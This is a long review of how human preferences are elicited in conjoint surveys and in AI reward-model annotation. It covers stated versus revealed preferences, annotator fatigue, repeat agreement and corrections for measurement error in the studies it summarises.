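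Later experiments, reported in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that people favour the option that is better on the main attribute most often when they choose or say how strongly they prefer one option, and least often when they match options or put a money value on them. Ratings fall in between. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that this happens because people give the main attribute more weight when they are trying to tell options apart than when they are trying to make them equal.

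Comparing two AI responses requires annotators to tell them apart. If annotators regard thoroughness as the main quality of a good answer, they will probably give it more weight when choosing than they would if they had to say how much extra reading it was worth. This bias need not be a problem in market research, because shoppers also choose between options, so the survey shares its bias with the behaviour it predicts. But chatbot users mostly get one answer, with no second answer to compare it with, so the extra weight that comparison gives to the main quality may not match what makes the answer useful to them.

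### Two choices against a written instruction

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the economists Ellis and Huang (2026) compared how well AI predicts people's choices from their written instructions and from their earlier choices. They asked 267 people in the United States to make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them. Participants had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices. The researchers gave the instructions to one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 and the 13 choices to another. Both copies then predicted what the same person would choose in 13 new pairs.

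The agent with the choices was right 74% of the time and the agent with the instructions 71%. An agent that knew nothing about the person was right 65% of the time, because some lotteries are better for almost anyone. Two difficult choices were enough to match the written instructions, but two easy ones, on which most people agree, brought the agent only to 68%.

The main problem was how people wrote their instructions. Ellis and Huang also had Claude read each participant's 13 choices and write instructions from them. An agent given Claude's instructions was right 73% of the time, which was not statistically different from the accuracy of an agent given the choices themselves. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, against 239 for people's own, and used the words "expected" and "value" seven times more often. So a written description can contain nearly all the useful information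 in the choices, but few people write one that does.

People with less consistent preferences had more trouble communicating them. Someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so under standard economic theory the preference should stay the same. Participants who showed no such inconsistencies communicated about equally well through instructions and choices. Each additional inconsistency was associated with a drop of 4.1 points for the agent given instructions and 2.6 points for the agent given choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that such preferences have more parts to explain, and that a person can act on them without being able to list those parts.

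Participants varied a good deal around these averages. Choices worked better for 46% of them, words worked better for 28%, and for the rest there was no difference. People weren't good at telling which worked better for them. Each had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, and excluding ties, 56% picked the better one, which is not reliably above chance.

The design does favor choices in one respect, because the test consisted of more choices between lotteries, several only slightly altered from the earlier ones. Preference reversals suggest that past choices would have been a poorer guide if the researchers had asked participants to price the new lotteries instead. Lotteries are also unusually easy to describe in numbers, and participants saw the average payoff and range of every one. A request for advice on a difficult email is not so easy to describe in numbers, and it comes with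 no such figures.

### What people say they want from AI, and what they reward

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines ordinary chatbot answers using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. People from many countries first said how important various qualities of AI responses were to them, then talked to several models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 participants and 29,347 responses.

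The importance ratings are flat in the way market researchers complain about. On a scale from 0 to 100, helpfulness averaged 90, factual accuracy 89, fluency 87, safety 81 and a range of viewpoints 76. Only creativity (70) and reflecting the participant's own values (54) were clearly lower. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at which qualities each person rated above their own average.

A planned analysis tested whether people who said they cared more about a quality gave higher scores to responses that had more of it. It measured the qualities with simple features of the text, such as the number of figures and names for factual content and the number of cautious phrases for safety. It found no clear sign of such a link. When a stated priority rose by one standard deviation, the weight of the matching feature rose by only 0.09 points on the 100-point scale, which could easily be chance.

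The text features turned out to be poor measures, so the result doesn't show that people don't know what they want. Responses with more cautious phrases, for example, did not strike participants as safer. Chen and colleagues then replaced the text features with other participants' opinions of each model, so that "factual" meant that others had found the model factual. Now the same rise in a stated priority increased the weight by 0.93 points. When they paired each priority with the wrong quality, the effect disappeared. They had planned this analysis only as a secondary check, and each model's ratings were so similar across qualities that the qualities are hard to separate cleanly. Still, it suggests that people's stated priorities contain information about how good a response seems to them, but little about which features of the text make it seem good.

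Specific requests predicted how much a person rewarded length, but general priorities such as "factual" or "helpful", taken relative to one another, did not. Longer responses got higher scores on average, but much less so from people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations. This held even when the researchers counted only requests made before the conversation being scored. The program that searched people's comments for such requests missed most of the indirect ones, so the true relationship may be stronger or weaker than estimated.

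People's specific requests and stated priorities did little to help predict their next choice. A model trained on everyone's ratings together put 65.8% of new pairs in the right order. Adding a person's specific requests raised this by 0.13 percentage points, and adding their stated priorities gave no detectable improvement. Switching to a better statistical model of the whole group, with no personal information, raised it by 1.11 points. People did differ in what they rewarded, but most had only about six conversations in the data. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations in half and estimated their tastes from each half, the two estimates were almost unrelated. In conjoint analysis, even sixteen well-designed questions are barely enough to estimate one person's part-worths.

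### Ratings and choices in reward models

Scoring each response on its own is a third option, between stating a principle and choosing a winner. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the chip maker Nvidia, compared reward models trained on scores with reward models trained on choices. Earlier comparisons had used different prompts and responses for the two kinds of model. Here annotators scored both responses to a prompt on five-point scales, then said which was better, by how much, and why.

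The researchers tested each reward model on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one response is known to be better. A model trained on helpfulness scores got 93.0% right. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on the choices got 91.5%, or 92.7% when strong preferences were given more weight in training. A model trained first on the scores and then on the choices got 93.7%. A further adjustment raised this to 94.1%, which led the public ranking on 1 October 2024. Neither format was clearly better, and combining them worked slightly better than using either alone, though the combined model was also trained on more answers.

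The two formats agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in scores and the direction and strength of the choice. This is less impressive given that annotators had just written down their scores when they chose. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores, annotators still leaned consistently towards one response, and Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that choices pick up finer differences. Some of this consistency could come from how they combined answers. They collected up to five choices per pair, allowed no ties, and kept the three most similar. If five people who see no difference each mark one response as "slightly better", at least three must pick the same response.

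Annotators' written reasons did not help. A model trained to write out a justification before naming the better response scored 88.1%, while a similar model trained to name only the winner scored 90.0%. Chen and colleagues found that when people gave a quality such as helpfulness as their reason for preferring a response, the reason matched how helpful they thought the response was but was only weakly related to measurable features of the text. This may explain why the written reasons did not help.

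*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (November 2024) reported that simple classifiers, which predict whether a response tends to win comparisons, generally made better reward models than Bradley–Terry. It also found that reward models learned more from comparisons between responses to different prompts than from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. However, these tests used an existing reward model in place of human annotators, so they show how much an algorithm can learn from consistent answers. People may find it much harder to compare responses to different prompts, such as a good poem and a good tax calculation.

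### Where words do better

Some wishes are hard to express by choosing between responses. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examines the instructions that 1,500 PRISM participants wrote for an imaginary AI model. Many participants separated what the AI should do by default from what it should do if someone asks. A person can write "keep it short unless I ask for detail" in one sentence. To convey the same rule through comparisons, a developer would need some pairs where the user asked for detail and some where they didn't, and a reward model that learned what distinguished them. Written instructions can also cover situations that have not come up yet, rather than only the two responses being compared.

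But the wording of a principle can be ambiguous. Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of participants asked for (49% did), and they meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. Even two researchers who coded the same instructions with the same list of values reached only moderate agreement about which values the instructions expressed. A developer who writes "be truthful" into a model's principles has left most of these disagreements to the model's interpretation.

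Market researchers' advice about importance questions applies here almost unchanged. "Be concise" is like saying that price is important, because nearly everyone agrees with it and it doesn't specify what to give up. "Leave out the background, even if I might need to ask for it later" states the trade-off. Similarly, in the PRISM results on length, researchers learned something from specific requests that they hadn't learned from general priorities.

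A developer could also have a model draft the instructions from a few of a person's difficult choices, then let the person correct them. The lottery experiment makes this look promising, although the quality of the draft matters. When Ellis and Huang repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it did no better with its own drafts than with what participants had written, but it did as well as Claude when it used Claude's drafts.

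People's words and choices sometimes conflict, and which one an AI agent follows currently seems to depend on the model. Ellis and Huang gave agents both a person's instructions and their past choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. The researchers connect this with Anthropic's practice of training on written principles and OpenAI's use of human comparisons, but the models differ in many other ways and the experiment could not isolate the cause. It is also unclear which model served people better. Someone who writes "avoid risk" and then keeps picking long shots may have described themselves badly, or may want the agent to be more careful than they are.

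## Fatigue over many questions

A single choice reveals little, so market researchers and AI developers ask each person for many. Later answers take less time to collect because the person has already read the instructions and got used to the layout, but they may be worse because the person is tired or bored.

### How fatigue would show

According to *Beyond the breaking point?* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2019), people who satisfice (answer with less effort than a question needs) tend to rush, skip instructions and pick options by their place on the page. A tired respondent in the laptop bag survey might click at random, always pick the bag on the left, or compare only the prices.

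These shortcuts distort the results in different ways. The differences show up in the average attribute effect, which is how much more often people choose an option when one attribute changes, averaged over everything else that varies. Suppose respondents choose bags with a handle 60% of the time and bags without one 40% of the time, an effect of 0.20. If a fifth of the answers become random, the shares become 58% and 42%, and the effect drops to 0.16. The effects of all the other attributes also shrink by a fifth, so the attributes keep the same ranking. Always picking the left bag shrinks the effects in the same way, provided the survey assigns bags to sides at random.

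Respondents who start looking only at price inflate the estimated effect of price and push the estimated effects of other attributes towards zero. Their answers also become easier to predict, so a researcher who checks only for random error will think they are concentrating better than before.

The distinction matters just as much for a reward model. In the earlier example, 77% of annotators preferred the short answer about cycling bags, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.2. If a fifth of them answered at random, about 71% would choose the short answer and the difference would shrink to 0.9, but the short answer would still score higher. If tired annotators instead chose the longer answer because it looked thorough, the developer would be training the model to write longer answers.

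### Early and late answers in commercial surveys

Johnson and Orme (1996), in *How Many Questions Should You Ask in Choice-Based Conjoint Studies?*, reanalysed 21 commercial surveys about products ranging from drinks to aeroplanes. Each respondent had answered 8 to 20 questions, giving about 100,000 answers in total. The survey software gave every respondent different questions, so Johnson and Orme could estimate part-worths from everyone's first answer alone, then from everyone's second answer, and so on.

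The study split respondents at random into two halves, estimated part-worths for each half, and squared the correlation between them. If people answered late questions carelessly, the two halves should agree less on those questions. In eight surveys with at least 300 respondents and ten questions, the squared correlation was 0.71 for the first question and 0.75 for the tenth. People took about 35 seconds on the first question and about 12 on the last few, so they got much faster without their answers becoming less reliable.

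Respondents' priorities did change. In the first question brand mattered 1.93 times as much as price, and by the tenth the two mattered equally. Brand lost importance between the first and second half of the questions in 14 of 18 surveys, and price gained importance in 15. Johnson and Orme think that people start by using brand as a stand-in for other qualities and then become better shoppers. The shift was smaller when respondents had already completed another conjoint exercise, which fits practice better than fatigue. Johnson and Orme don't know which answers are more accurate, but suggest that early ones may better reflect impulse purchases and later ones purchases that people think over.

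The split-half test has a blind spot, though. If everyone takes the same shortcut, the two halves will agree better than ever.

Transport researchers debated this too. In 1994 Bradley and Daly reported that random error grew as people worked through a series of choices. Their paper became the standard argument for short surveys, although its evidence on fatigue came from one dataset. *Not Bored Yet* (2012), which Daly wrote with Hess and Hensher, found no clear growth in random error across several surveys, but the weight people gave to particular attributes varied from question to question.

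Annotators may go through a similar change. They might judge their first few pairs by obvious features such as length or a confident tone, and learn with practice to look for mistakes. In that case, a developer should distrust the earliest judgements most.

### Thirty elections in a row

In 2015 a team of political scientists paid 4,921 people $1.25 each to choose between two invented candidates for US president. The respondents, recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, each made 30 of these choices in a row, many more than usual. They always saw each candidate's education and party, along with 2 to 18 other attributes, such as religion or favourite sport. The table shows how strongly education and party affected choices at three points in the survey.

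| Question | Effect of education | Effect of party | Share of variation in choices that the two explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.186 | 0.263 | 10.4% |
| 2 | 0.152 | 0.238 | 7.9% |
| 30 | 0.140 | 0.233 | 7.5% |

About three quarters of the fall in the education effect, and more than four fifths of the fall in the party effect, came between the first question and the second, which is too early for fatigue to explain it. Over the next 28 questions, the education effect fell by only 0.012 more, about the size of the statistical error. Hardly anyone dropped out, so the steady results can't be explained by tired people leaving.

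The early drop may be related to what Johnson and Orme found. Party gives voters roughly the same kind of information that a brand gives shoppers, and people may rely on it most when the task is new. This is a guess, since the experiment did not test why the first answer differed.

The team repeated the survey with 1,613 people from a second commercial panel, whose members generally take fewer surveys, and got the same pattern. They cautioned that it might not hold for other topics or respondents. Americans are used to comparing presidential candidates, and people might tire sooner of judging something like the details of a complicated policy. Both groups were volunteers from online panels, with practice at surveys and some incentive to pay attention. The researchers did not test more than 30 questions, and did not recommend that others routinely ask that many.

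### More to read in each question

The same team then varied how much people had to read. This is hard to test because adding an attribute can change what people infer from the others. Voters who see only a candidate's party may use it to guess the candidate's position on same-sex marriage. When the survey states the position, party matters less, even to people who read everything. Bansak and colleagues therefore first asked people to guess possible extra attributes from the main ones, and looked for those they could not guess.

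One experiment added irrelevant details about Senate candidates, such as the name of a famous relative. Without these details, Mechanical Turk respondents were 19.8 percentage points more likely to choose a candidate from their own party. With up to 35 of them, the effect never fell below 14.7 points, which suggests that people are good at ignoring irrelevant details.

Another experiment asked people to choose between hotel rooms and varied the number of extra attributes that guests might care about, such as the material of the pillows. An ocean view raised a room's chances of being chosen by 17.5 percentage points with no extra attributes, 14.1 with six, and 8.2 with eighteen. The effects of the bed and the wireless internet also fell by more than half, so the main attributes kept roughly the same importance relative to one another.

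Bansak and colleagues attribute the decline to satisficing, but part of it could occur without satisficing. Even a guest who reads every line will choose a room for its view less often when the rooms also differ in many other ways.

Either explanation is relevant to AI comparisons. Two page-long answers can differ in far more than 22 ways, and many of those differences matter to the reader, so accuracy will decide fewer choices even if annotators value it just as much. Annotators also have to find factual errors themselves, whereas a hotel survey lists each attribute on its own labelled line.

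### A survey that did find fatigue

In a study published in Sawtooth Software's *Proceedings of the Analytics & Insights Summit* (2024), Carl Johan Ekstromer of the research firm SKIM tried to find the point at which people give up. Americans who used mobile payment apps, or would consider using one, answered 32 questions with four options each. The survey had simple, medium and complex versions, each with more than 500 respondents, and smaller groups answered only 12 questions.

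When Ekstromer asked people whether they had changed how they chose during the survey, those with 32 questions were not consistently more likely to say yes. The survey also contained trap questions, in which one option was plainly worse than another, such as the same product at a higher price. In the simple and medium versions, people chose the worse option no more often at question 30 than at question 6. In the complex version, the share who chose it rose from 4% to 9%. This is what one would expect if difficult questions tire people faster, though Ekstromer regards it as an exception to a negative result.

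The clearest sign of fatigue came when Ekstromer estimated part-worths from eight questions at a time and used them to predict each person's answer to question 5. In all three versions, the predictions tended to get worse as the eight questions came from later in the survey. Ekstromer concludes that fatigue is real, but practice could also explain the result. If people's priorities shift with practice, their late answers will predict an early choice like question 5 badly even if they aren't tired. Predicting a late question as well would have helped separate the two explanations.

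Later answers still improved the predictions up to about question 25, after which accuracy levelled off and slipped a little. Sawtooth Software's manual *Selecting the Number of Tasks* gives similar advice, warning, based on experience, that more than about 30 conjoint questions may produce poor data.

### From minutes to weeks

In the surveys that Johnson and Orme studied, 20 questions took about five minutes. An annotator who spends three minutes on each pair of responses compares 20 pairs in an hour and 120 in a six-hour day. The survey evidence therefore covers only the first few minutes of a job that can last for weeks.

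Some AI preference studies are short enough for it to apply. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) showed 15,000 people in five countries 20 prompts each, with four responses per prompt. That is a typical number of questions for a conjoint survey, but respondents had to read passages of text instead of short tables.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports on longer work by only three students. Over about ten weeks, they labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, mainly as positive, negative or neutral. Their task differed from comparing AI responses but was similarly repetitive. Agreement between the students fell from 92 in the first full batch to 60 in the seventh, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would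 produce.

The students also began to give the same label more times in a row. These runs averaged 1.4 to 1.5 labels in the training batch and 1.7 to 1.9 in the last two batches, with a clear increase for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of labelling on autopilot. But the change is modest. Given the dataset's mix of labels, even a perfectly careful annotator would average runs of about 1.6 if the tweets arrived in random order.

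Speed was a poor warning sign, as in the commercial surveys. The students' time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under nine, but the largest speed-up came before agreement fell, and they labelled the tweets they disagreed about no faster than the rest.

Agreement was most closely related to timing. It was 98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another, and 65 when their labels were more than a day apart. In the last batch, which ran into the end of the semester, the average gap was over 20 days. The students may have been tired of tweets or busy with coursework, or their standards may have diverged over the weeks. They may also have worked side by side at first and discussed the tweets, which would help explain the high early agreement, although the software did not show them each other's labels. Three people are too few to separate these explanations.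 Abdulmumin and colleagues mention that agreement also declined from batch to batch in an earlier project on Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá tweets, but its researchers did not investigate why.

Simulations can't fill this gap. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) tests a system that assigns work based partly on annotators' mood and fatigue, but it uses simulated annotators whose fatigue rises when they reach set numbers of labels. The system may be useful if real annotators behave like that, but the simulation only assumes that they do.

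### Strain that pushes answers one way

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, worry more about distressed annotators than about careless answers. They hypothesize that people who work under sustained strain, for instance while reading about abuse or self-harm, come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation.

Suppose strain affects 20% of judgements and makes annotators 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting response in those cases. The overall share of judgements favouring that response rises by three points (0.20 × 15), and adding more annotators under the same conditions doesn't reduce the shift.

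Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation between answers within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's arithmetic is sound, but they invented the inputs for illustration. They collected no data from annotators, and they acknowledge that most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing responses. They propose a pilot study on the outputs of published models, which could show whether their measures of comforting language work, but not whether annotators' distress caused that language.

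Their paper is more useful as a guide to what developers should look for in their own records. The hypothesis gains support if an annotator's choices drift within a session after exposure to distressing prompts, and the drift remains after accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions. It loses support if the choices stay stable. Checking this requires records of who judged what and when, which outsiders rarely have.

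### An experiment that would settle it

Zhang and colleagues may already have the data to test for fatigue over 20 comparisons. They drew each person's 20 prompts at random from a set of 60, and about 5,000 people saw each prompt. If the order was also random, about 250 people saw each prompt in each position from first to twentieth, and a researcher could compare choices on the same prompt across positions.

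Testing for fatigue over days and weeks needs a new experiment. A developer could randomly assign annotators to one-hour or six-hour shifts for a month, with the same instructions and hourly pay. The ordinary work would include test pairs in which correctness and length vary independently, as attributes do in a conjoint design. Each test pair would appear early in a shift for half the annotators and late for the rest. People contradict themselves even when fresh, so the developer would look for a change between early and late answers.

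If the effects of correctness and length on annotators' choices shrink together, tired annotators are adding noise, and the developer can compensate by collecting more answers. If correctness loses influence while length gains it, more answers from tired people will only make the reward model fit the wrong preference more closely. If correctness gains influence, practice is outweighing fatigue. Random breaks would help distinguish tiredness from a lasting change in an annotator's standards, because rest should cure only the tiredness.

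The experiment does not need to be large. Detecting a drop from 85% to 80% in how often annotators choose the correct response takes roughly 900 judgements early in the shift and 900 late. Fifty annotators could provide these if each judged 18 test pairs early and 18 late, or somewhat more to allow for the similarity among one person's answers.

The developer could then train one reward model on answers from the first hour of the long shifts and another on the same number of answers from the last hour, and see which better predicts rested annotators' choices on new pairs. If the two models do equally well, and annotators don't increasingly favour longer responses on the test pairs, six-hour shifts are probably safe for that kind of work.

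## How often people repeat their own choice

Even a rested person often gives two different answers to the same question. Survey researchers measure repeat agreement, the share of cases in which someone gives the same answer when asked an identical question again. This lets them estimate how much of the disagreement in a survey is between people and how much comes from individuals changing their own answers. AI developers seldom show an annotator the same pair twice, so they usually can't separate the two.

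### The same question a few minutes later

Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, ran 13 surveys with 9,472 respondents. They replicated eight published conjoint studies on topics such as housing developments, climate agreements and immigration. Each respondent answered five questions and then saw the first one again, with the two options' positions swapped. People chose the same option 77% of the time on average, ranging from 73.0% to 80.7% across the eight studies. Choosing at random would give 50%.

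Inattention and fatigue don't explain the inconsistency well. The researchers had already dropped people who failed an attention check, and the repeat came after only a handful of questions. Nobody in any of the surveys reported noticing the repeat. When another survey repeated its questions about a week later, agreement was 79.5%, so most of the inconsistency seems to arise at the moment of choice rather than from people changing their minds. Agreement in that survey was between 87% and 97% on ordinary questions about the same issues, where stating a view on one attribute is easier than weighing several at once.

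The averages, however, were very stable. Clayton and colleagues compared 170 average attribute effects from the original studies with those from their new respondents, and the median correlation within a study was 0.9. Even when people choose inconsistently, other researchers can reproduce the results, but those results can all be wrong by the same amount.

### Why averaging does not remove the error

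Suppose each person truly prefers one option in a pair, but reports the other with probability t. Two answers to the same question agree if both are true or both are swapped, so

repeat agreement = (1 − t)² + t² = 1 − 2t(1 − t)

Writing R for repeat agreement and solving for t gives

t = [1 − √(2R − 1)] / 2

If people contradict themselves on a quarter of the repeated questions (R = 0.75), only about 15% of their individual answers misreport what they prefer (t ≈ 0.15).

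Swapped answers pull every share towards one half. Return to the respondents who choose bags with a handle 60% of the time and bags without one 40% of the time, an effect of 0.20. If they swap 15% of their answers, the first share becomes 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 57%, the second becomes 43%, and the effect falls to 0.14. In general,

measured effect = true effect × (1 − 2t)

so the researcher recovers the true effect by dividing 0.14 by 0.7, which gives 0.20.

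A larger survey would only measure the 0.14 more precisely, because the errors don't cancel out as they would over many weighings of a parcel. With two options, someone who prefers the bag with a handle can err only by choosing the bag without one. When more people prefer the handle, more people can make that mistake than the opposite one. As with random clicking, though, the ranking of the attributes stays the same.

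The correction assumes that everyone has a definite preference within each pair, but someone who barely cares which bag they get isn't making a mistake by choosing one today and the other tomorrow. The uncorrected 0.14 may also forecast purchases better if shoppers are as inconsistent in the shop as in the survey.

### How comparisons between groups reverse

Clayton and colleagues often found that younger, male and non-white respondents were less likely to repeat their own choices. This makes comparisons between groups unreliable, because inconsistency shrinks each group's estimated effects by a different factor.

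Suppose the handle has a true effect of 0.24 among younger buyers and 0.20 among older ones. Repeat agreement is 68% for younger buyers and 82% for older ones, so the younger group swaps 20% of its answers and the older group 10%. The measured effect is then 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.14 for younger buyers and 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.16 for older ones. The handle seems to matter more to older buyers, even though its true effect is larger among younger ones.

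Clayton and colleagues recalculated 1,870 such differences between groups. After the correction, 82% were larger, 12% were smaller and 5% had reversed. One of the original studies had reported that Republicans were more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who work as house cleaners, and the correction reversed this difference. In another, a gap of four percentage points between men's and women's views of immigrants who had entered without authorisation almost disappeared. The reversal rate may be lower than 5% for ordinary comparisons, because some of the groups compared here, such as attentive and inattentive respondents, were likely to differ in how consistently they chose.

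Reward models are usually trained on everyone's pooled answers, which creates a similar problem. Suppose half the annotators are younger and prefer the short answer about cycling bags, and half are older and prefer the long one. With the same swap rates as before, the short answer wins 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45% of comparisons. The reward model therefore learns to score long answers higher, even though the annotators are evenly split, because the older group chooses more consistently.

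### Strong preferences or consistent answers

The logit formula contains a version of the same difficulty, which choice researchers call the scale problem. With the size of the random error written out as s, the formula is

P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B) / s)]

Choices reveal only the ratio of the value difference to s. Suppose annotators at one company choose the factually correct response 73% of the time, and annotators at another choose it 88% of the time. The ratios are 1 and 2, so the second group may care twice as much about correctness, or it may care just as much as the first and make smaller errors.

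*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* treats s as a constant that the scores can absorb. This is harmless when a developer only wants to rank responses for one group of annotators, but it matters when the developer compares two groups or combines data from two sources.

Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a partial solution for choice surveys in 1993. If two groups differ only in their random error, all the part-worths of one group should be the same multiple of the other's. Suppose the first group's part-worths are 1.0 for correctness, 0.5 for brevity and 0.2 for a friendly tone. If the second group's are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.4, random error alone could explain the difference. If the second group's are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.2, the groups want different things. The researcher estimates the best common multiplier and tests whether the remaining differences are larger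 than chance would produce. Even if the part-worths match perfectly after this adjustment, one group may care more about everything.

A reward model has no part-worths to compare, so a developer would have to give both groups specially designed test pairs, like those proposed for detecting fatigue.

Asking each question twice separates two cases with the same pooled score. If 60% of annotators always want short answers and the rest always want long ones, repeat agreement is 100%. If every annotator chooses the short answer six times in ten, repeat agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. A developer could please more people by giving the two groups different models in the first case, but the second case has no such groups. Asking twice doesn't solve the scale problem, because strong preferences and small errors both raise repeat agreement.

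### Repeated comparisons of AI responses

The most direct evidence from AI comparisons comes from a small part of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots. Participants compared two responses to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one generated with access to stored facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68%. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

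With so few comparisons, the margin of error is at least 11 points, so the true figure could be as high as the 77% in political surveys. The two figures also measure slightly different things, because annotators in the chatbot study could say that the responses were about the same. Some of the remaining 32% may therefore have changed to a tie rather than to the other response.

Swapped answers also make a reward model look worse than it is. A model that knew every annotator's true preferences would match only a fraction 1 − t of their answers. The 74% agreement on strong preferences implies that t is about 0.15, so even that model would score only about 85%. The researchers trained a reward model that predicted 72.8% of strong preferences. If the annotators' swaps were unrelated to the model's mistakes, it matched their true preferences about 83% of the time, though this estimate depends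 on only 46 repeated judgements.

People can judge long texts consistently when asked a suitable question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again with the order reversed. Every second rating was within one point of the first. This is a lenient test, and judging similarity differs from stating a preference, but random ratings would pass only about half the time. The annotators were this consistent with themselves even though they agreed only weakly with one another about similarity of meaning.

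### What the PRISM and PluriHarms figures measure

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in PRISM's chatbot scores and in a second public dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Neither dataset was designed to measure inconsistency, so they searched for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

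Most of the items behind these figures were not identical, so the figures are not rates of repeat disagreement. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had the same prompt, but only 65 also had the same response. Two different responses can deserve different scores. In four of the seven PluriHarms pairs, the researchers judged one request more harmful than the other, and roughly 100 of the 240 gaps in that dataset went in the direction they expected.

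Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where a person gave different scores to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference. Because they started from inconsistent cases, we can't use the 44 to estimate how often people score an identical response consistently.

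The PluriHarms pairs do help show whether errors cancel. Two requests asked, in different words, how to find security flaws in an app. For 22% of annotators the two ratings differed by more than 30 points, yet the averages were 48 and 49, so the individual differences cancelled almost entirely. Two other requests, both asking how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, averaged 80 and 65. Adding more annotators would not close that gap, whether the wording misled people or they saw a real difference that the researchers missed.

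Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. For this analysis, they measured inconsistency by comparing the spread of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, with the spread of random sets of that person's ratings. A careful annotator can look inconsistent by this measure, because rating a mild privacy request 10 and a serious one 90 widens the spread within the theme.

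They then split the annotators at the median for consistency and simulated panels of five. Panels from the more consistent half gave a different majority label from panels drawn from everyone for 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so for 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% figure appears to be the two counts added together. Dropping the less consistent annotators seems to have changed only about 11% of the labels. Some of those changes would probably occur with any random half, because a few votes decide the label when opinion is almost evenly split. But the less consistent half rated requests 13 points less harmful on average, so removing them also makes the labels stricter.

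A developer could get much better evidence cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but this is too few to judge individuals. An annotator who makes the same choice 77% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95% on 20 repeated items. Pooling the repeats from many annotators would give a precise average.

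Survey researchers can sometimes estimate how often people repeat their own choice without asking the same question twice. Clayton and colleagues compared pairs of questions that differed in three, four or more attributes, measured how agreement rose as the questions became more alike, and extrapolated to zero differences. The estimates came close to the directly measured figures in all eight studies. AI developers can't copy this method directly, because nobody can count the attributes on which two pairs of texts differ.

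### Choosing between kidney patients again and again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested consistency much more thoroughly than any of the AI studies. They asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two experiments, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, time on the waiting list, elderly dependants, weight and the hours they could work afterwards. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The results cover 52 people who answered at least half the questions.

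People made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on the three easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on the three contested ones. These figures measure how often a person picks whichever patient in a pair they pick more often, so they can't fall below 50% and aren't the same as repeat agreement. Allowing for differences between people, they correspond to repeat agreement of around 80% on the contested pairs, close to the figure for political surveys.

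Rushing does not seem to explain the inconsistency. On the contested pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice (11 to 14 seconds on average) than when they stuck to it (9 to 10 seconds). They also departed from it more often when their own answers implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers from each session. Models of the same person from different days agreed on 80% of all possible pairs of patients, hardly more than the 73% for models of two different people. This understates the gap, because the models of different people used all their sessions and so had more data. Models of an imaginary participant who followed a fixed rule agreed on only 89% across sessions, so not all of the disagreement comes from people answering inconsistently. Still, a developer personalising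 a system should be wary of learning someone's values from a single session.

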